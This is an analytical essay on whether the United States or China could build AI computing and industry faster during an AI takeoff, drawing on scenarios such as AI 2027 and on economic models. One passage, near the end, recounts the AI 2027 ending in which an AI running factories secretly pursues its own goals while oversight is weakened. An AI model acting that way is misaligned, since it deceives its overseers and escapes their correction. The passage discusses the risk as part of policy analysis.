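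China has already planned far more data center space than its chipmakers can fill. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which would need only about 2.2 GW. At that rate, the 20 GW of Chinese projects with completion dates could hold nine years of Huawei's production. Some of the space will go to ordinary servers and imported chips, but building more data centers without committed customers would do little to speed up Chinese AI.

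赛格大道 explains that local officials have targets for investment, racks and computing capacity, while companies care about how many hours they can sell, so a city can meet its targets with a data center that nobody uses. The Strategist reports that Guizhou, an early leader, hasn't made a profit on its data centers despite large subsidies. The half-empty center outside the western city costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

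Private builders' finances are stretched as well. GDS is building about 12 billion yuan of data centers in 2026 but paying only 8.5 billion during the year, so its suppliers must wait for the rest. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and each spent more cash than it took in.

The waste is worst when a city buys chips before it has customers, because the chips may be obsolete in a few years. A substation near Beijing with no data center attached is a much less risky investment. Because approval takes 18 months, a substation is also what a builder in a hurry would most need to have already in place.

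## Forecasts of which country could build fastest in a takeoff

How much China's building speed would matter in a takeoff depends on what is scarcest at the time, which would probably change as the takeoff went on. For example, a finished substation saves a data center builder about 18 months, but only if the builder can also get chips.

A takeoff can be divided into two phases. In the *computing race*, companies install as many AI chips as they can, in data centers that people build in ordinary ways. In the *industrial expansion*, AI largely runs factories, mines and building sites, and robots do most of the manual work. The computing race has already started. An industrial expansion of this kind has never happened, so forecasts of it rely on scenarios and economic models.

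### Two scenarios

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly above ChinaTalk's higher estimate. The Chinese government sends most new chips to a data center at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The site has enough power for the world's largest cluster at least a year before it has enough chips to build one. An American company stays ahead and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task, by the end of 2027.

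In the ending where neither country slows down, both then create special economic zones, where officials waive red tape and AI plans the construction. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. China's political system gives it no particular advantage here, because the American government waives its rules too.

Kokotajlo explained the pace in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. He and his colleagues started from how fast countries have converted their economies in wartime, then guessed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. They reasoned that the best human managers are already several times faster than ordinary ones, so people are probably far below the limit. The speed of the best managers is weak evidence about a whole economy, because one well-run company can outpace its rivals by buying from existing suppliers, while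 a national expansion needs the suppliers to speed up as well. Kokotajlo also said he had moved his median date for human-level AI to 2029.

Romeo Dean, who worked on *AI 2027*, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, in which the winner depends on how fast the takeoff is. In the story, around 2029, China has a fivefold lead in energy, skilled people and robots, while the United States has a fivefold lead in capital and computing power. AI automates coding in early 2033. If superintelligence follows within months, the United States wins because it starts with more computing power. If it takes more than two years, China has time to catch up on chips and use its robots.

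In the slow version, Chinese AI chip production grows eightfold in the three years to early 2034, compared with fourfold in the West. By Dean's numbers, this brings China level with the West, since its quality-adjusted output was half the West's in 2031, though he describes it as a Chinese lead. China also mass-produces its own EUV scanners by 2031. Dean wrote the scenario in three days, and after talking to experts he now thinks Chinese lithography will probably take longer.

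### The scarcest input

A simple calculation shows why the chip shortage matters so much in the computing race. For each input, estimate how many gigawatts of AI servers a year's supply could support. Then:

usable computing = the smallest of (chips, power, buildings, money)

| Illustration (GW of servers a year) | Chips | Power | Buildings | Money | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
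| China with twice the power | 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| China with four times the chips | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| United States | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| United States with twice the chips | 20 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

The chip figures roughly match the expected 2026 output of Huawei and Nvidia, counting every Nvidia chip as staying in the United States. China's 10 GW of power is what the wind and solar plants it added in 2025 can supply beyond that year's growth in demand. The other figures are assumptions.

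Doubling China's power adds no usable computing, while quadrupling its chips more than doubles the total. If the United States had twice as many chips, as in the last row, it would run short of power and buildings, and faster construction would start to increase its usable computing.

Cheap power can partly make up for inefficient chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a country needs. To match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make about 39 million Ascend chips, 26 times its expected production. China's underused coal plants could probably supply the roughly 57 GW those chips would draw, but SMIC and CXMT are far from able to supply the chips and memory.

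### What a delay costs

Another calculation gives the value of building sooner. Suppose two countries place equal orders for data centers, the orders double every *T* years, and one country finishes each project *D* years sooner. At any moment, the faster country has installed more by this factor:

advantage = 2^(D/T)

| Illustration | Orders double every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
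| 1 year sooner | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years sooner | 4.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 years sooner | 16 times | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |

A two-year advantage that is modest in ordinary times would therefore be very large in a takeoff. Kokotajlo says the computing that companies use for AI training has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it doubles every seven or eight months, and a one-year delay leaves a company with a third of the computing it would otherwise have had.

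A tenfold shortage of chips would set China back about 3.3 doublings. To draw level, it would have to build 3.3 years sooner if orders doubled every year, or ten years sooner if they doubled every three years. On Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia will produce about 21 times as much computing power as China's chipmakers in 2026, a wider gap of 4.4 doublings.

China doesn't have a two-year advantage on every kind of project. The best American builders finish the first phase of a data center in about a year, roughly as long as builders in Ulanqab take. China's advantage is largest for power lines and for sites that have to wait for a grid connection. It would shrink if American companies ordered early in anticipation of delays.

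The formula assumes that both countries' orders grow at the same rate, which keeps the faster builder's advantage fixed. That assumption fails in the industrial expansion, when a new factory can make equipment for the next one and the faster builder can pull further ahead.

### The "electron gap"

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI pointed out that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and asked for a national effort to build 100 GW a year. In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that on current trends China would have far more AI computing than the rest of the world. He argued that electricity was becoming the main limit on AI and that China would eventually solve its chip problem. Both OpenAI and Musk's xAI need a lot of power and would benefit from faster permits, so they have a reason to stress the danger, though they may still be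 right.

OpenAI takes a more balanced view in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which lists American strengths in frontier labs, capital markets and large cloud companies before turning to power constraints.

Comparing China's annual additions of 429 GW with America's 51 GW exaggerates the gap, because China adds mostly solar and wind and needs most of the energy for other users. In the United States, demand outside data centers grows slowly, so data centers can use a larger share of the new supply. China's idle coal plants and wasted renewable power support the warning better than its annual additions do.

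The Chinese government is also trying to coordinate data centers and power supply more closely. Global Neighbours' *China’s AI boom is rewiring its power grid* reports that four government bodies issued a joint plan on 8 May 2026 to secure energy for AI by 2027. American companies mostly have to arrange power project by project.

A reader of Dean's scenario calculated that power shouldn't limit the United States at all. In Texas, a $20,000 chip that draws 1 kilowatt would need about 5 kilowatts of solar panels, costing $500, and $3,600 of batteries. The estimate leaves out land, frames, wiring and labor, which are most of the cost of an American solar farm. If the finished farm is assumed to cost $1.20 per watt, the total with batteries is $9,600, about half the price of the chip. But the panels would outlast several generations of chips, so a company with enough money would still pay for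 them. Another reader replied that the real obstacle is getting permission to build where the power is needed.

The existing American grid also has some spare capacity. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that it could serve 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made when demand is highest. That is a national total, and a particular site may still lack a power line or substation.

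Power constraints make American data centers more expensive and sometimes late, but SemiAnalysis' nearly unchanged forecast for 2026 suggests they don't yet limit how much the country builds overall.

This could change within a few years. The United States generates an average of about 500 GW, and its 56 GW of data center capacity equals 11 percent of that. If that capacity doubled every year, it would reach 448 GW by the end of 2029, nearly as much as the country generates now. China generates an average of about 1,210 GW, and its 24 GW of data center capacity equals only 2 percent of that. China's capacity could therefore go through about two and a half more doublings than US capacity before reaching the same share. This advantage matters only if China has chips for those data centers. Better chips can also let computing grow faster than power use.

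### Chips, capital and forecasts to 2030

Published forecasts mostly favor the United States until 2030. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that from 2024 to 2030, data centers' annual electricity use would rise by about 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the United States, to around 420 TWh, and by about 175 TWh in China, to around 275 TWh.

The American figure already looks too low. If the 56 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2026 ran at 70 percent utilization with a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 410 TWh a year. Forecasts of electricity use can therefore be several years out of date soon after publication, and they are a poor guide to how much AI computing each country gets from its power.

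Chip forecasts show a much larger difference. Even Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 is below Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

The United States also has an advantage in funding. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were investing at a rate of about $80 billion a year in the second quarter. China's cheaper buildings narrow the gap, and its state banks could lend far more in an emergency, but more lending wouldn't produce advanced chips for several years.

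China's policies suggest that chips are scarce. In DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that export controls are pushing the government to get more work out of the hardware it already has. One method is the planned national computing network.

The AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, and that they have limited time to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it also has a commercial interest in that policy.

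The greatest danger to the American lead is the country's dependence on Taiwan for chips. In Dean's scenario, a Chinese blockade in 2034 cuts the American supply of new AI chips by 40 percent, even though much of the production has moved to the United States by then. A blockade in 2026 would probably cut it by much more. China would lose chips too, but it has spent years preparing to do without foreign suppliers.

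### Allies and emergencies

Some people expect democracies to build much faster if they feel threatened. Kokotajlo's main example is the American aircraft industry in the Second World War, when car factories switched to making bombers. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year on average.

The precedent shows that elections and private ownership don't prevent a rapid expansion. But the United States then had the world's largest manufacturing industry and many unemployed workers. China now has the largest, and American builders are short of electricians. Germany's emergency gas terminal of 2022 is a more recent but much smaller example of a democracy building quickly.

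A country can also build abroad. American companies are helping to develop a planned 5 GW data center campus in Abu Dhabi, where land and power are easier to get. In Dean's scenario, American AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home in 2028, but later find that Chinese spies break into the foreign sites much more often than the domestic ones. A government worried about theft might therefore keep its most important systems at home.

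Allies matter even more for manufacturing. Japan and Germany make industrial robots and machine tools, South Korea makes memory chips and ships, and the Netherlands makes the EUV scanners that China can't buy. The United States can't match Chinese industry alone, but it comes much closer with its allies. They would all have to agree quickly on who gets scarce equipment, and the dispute over the MATCH Act suggests this would be difficult.

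### An economy that can build its own workers

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy that reinvests everything it produces could at most double about once a year, without any new technology beyond the automation itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost. Binder calculates this maximum from official American tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, after replacing the workers with robots and computers.

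Reaching the fastest growth rate takes longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. At that rate, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of American output and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, according to the first part of Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Electricity takes about four years to double, then about two to double again.

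This favors China, which makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States and has a much larger machinery industry. It would start closer to the mix of industries that grows fastest. But Binder's calculations cover the United States and other rich countries, not China, so they don't show how large China's advantage would be.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tests how the transition depends on saving and on the delay between investing in a plant and using it. The table gives the time electricity output takes to double if factories run around the clock:

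| Share of output saved | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Builders spend the money gradually, so Binder treats the average delay as about half the construction time. The columns therefore roughly correspond to one-year and two-year builds. A country that saved half its output and built in one year would double its electricity 2.4 years before a country that saved 30 percent and built in two. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share, though a military race could raise the American share too.

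Construction speed matters less once the new economy is established. With a short delay for equipment, the growth rate is 0.66 a year with one-year builds and 0.59 with two-year builds. After five years, the faster builder would be only about 40 percent ahead.

The energy source matters more. Running everything on solar panels and four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs, would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, because solar power needs so much equipment per unit of energy. China therefore leads in manufacturing equipment for an energy source that would allow only relatively slow growth, although oil and gas would get more expensive as the economy expanded.

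Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AGI a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when it will arrive. He also writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A short delay hardly affects whether the expansion happens but could decide which country leads it, so regulation is more important in this phase than "rounding error" suggests. Binder notes that if one American state banned the robots, builders could move to the next. That limits the damage from local opposition, but not from a national ban.

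One reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the model assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry, and real governments and companies would make many mistakes.

### Whether one country could leave the others behind

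In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that if growth keeps speeding up as an economy gets bigger, a group of trading partners that starts with more than half of world output could pull further ahead until it produced nearly everything. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it has more than half. Davidson thinks China might pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial buildout.

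The strongest objection is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI companies to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The first advanced robots would then come from German factories, and each generation of robots would build the next one nearby. An American lead in computing could therefore produce an industrial expansion mostly in other countries.

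A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI did all the research, because there would be no human employees to leak them. With a large enough head start, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Secrecy may work for software, but a rival can still buy a robot and take it apart. Davidson says he is most uncertain about the spread of technology.

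Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. China's record makes this plausible. China can reserve land, order state companies to build and keep financing projects that lose money. But it would need access to advanced AI soon after the United States had it, and many more chips to run it.

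### What would change on building sites

AI would probably speed up planning before construction. It could design a substation, compare routes for a power line and draft an environmental report in hours. American developers might gain more from this than Chinese ones, because their lead times are longer and involve more paperwork. But AI wouldn't shorten a public comment period or make a landowner sell, so some delays would remain unless laws changed.

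Labor would remain scarce until robots were good enough to do the work. Kokotajlo suggests that AI could watch through untrained workers' phones and tell them where each part goes. This would help most where skilled workers are hardest to find, including in the United States. China starts with far more construction workers, and its housing slump has left many of them looking for work.

The construction industry's history is a reason for caution. Potter (2026), in *Construction Costs Rarely Fall*, reports that construction productivity has been stagnant or falling for decades in the United States and most other large, wealthy countries. Computers transformed architects' offices during that time but didn't make building sites much more productive. Robots that replaced construction workers would be a much bigger change, but they would have to work in mud, in bad weather and on unfinished floors.

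If robots did become good builders, China would be well placed to make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes provinces investing in local companies whose AI learns from workers on factory floors. In Dean's scenario, China has 200 million robots in 2032 and the United States 40 million, because a Chinese robot costs a fifth as much. He bases those numbers mostly on intuition. MERICS's *China’s next five-year bet* warns that enthusiasm for AI and robots in the Five-Year Plan doesn't guarantee success.

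China makes most of the world's solar equipment, batteries and transformers, while large gas turbines come mainly from GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. All three companies have long waiting lists. In a takeoff, the United States could rely on gas turbines at first but would struggle to multiply turbine production quickly. It could also import Chinese solar panels, unless Beijing restricted their export as it did with rare earths in 2025.

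Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes Western governments for concentrating on chips, cloud computing and AI models while China strengthens its position in the industries these depend on. The criticism is weak for the next two or three years, when China's biggest shortage will be chips. It becomes much stronger if AI can run factories, because metals, machines and batteries would then limit growth.

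### Mistakes at high speed

Rapid growth makes a wrong decision more damaging. If an economy doubles every year, half of its productive equipment is less than a year old. A government that favored the wrong kind of factory for one year could therefore misdirect up to half of that equipment.

China has made this kind of mistake at slower speeds, in the coal boom of 2015 and in building data centers that sat empty. Local officials caused part of the waste, and Beijing's instructions made it worse by pushing every province in the same direction.

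AI might help a government notice such mistakes sooner. But a reader of Forethought's discussion raised an old problem with central planning: without market prices, planners can't easily tell what people want or how much they will pay for it. A planner could use AI to work out how to make a million tables and still not know whether anyone needs them. This matters less when the aim is to build more power plants and chips, as it would be early in an industrial expansion.

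The planner's aims could also be wrong. In the ending of *AI 2027* where both countries race, the AI that manages the factories secretly pursues its own goals, and waiving the rules removes some of the people who might have noticed. People might still miss this under a slow approval process, but they would have more time to look for it.

### Which country each phase favors

The United States would very likely keep its lead in computing power for at least the first two years of a takeoff that began now. It has more chips, capital and data centers, and new Chinese fabs would open too late to change that. A blockade of Taiwan is the most likely reason this forecast would be wrong. After 2030, the outcome depends heavily on whether China can make its own advanced lithography scanners, which experts disagree about.

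China would be the country most likely to expand its industry fastest if its AI were roughly as good as America's, although this is much less certain. It has more industry, electricity and construction workers, and probably needs less time to start new projects. If its AI were a year or more behind, the United States and its allies could use theirs to start expanding first. In an economy that doubles every year, a one-year head start would make their economy twice as large as it would otherwise be at any given time.

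The speed of the takeoff may therefore matter more than either country's construction record. If superintelligence arrived within months, neither country could build many power plants or fabs in time, so the one with the most working chips would have the advantage. A takeoff lasting five years or more would give China time to use its factories and spare power.

An agreement between the two governments could extend that time further. In *AI 2040*, a plan that Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year during the delay. Over ten years of such growth, even a small difference in how fast the two countries build could become very large.
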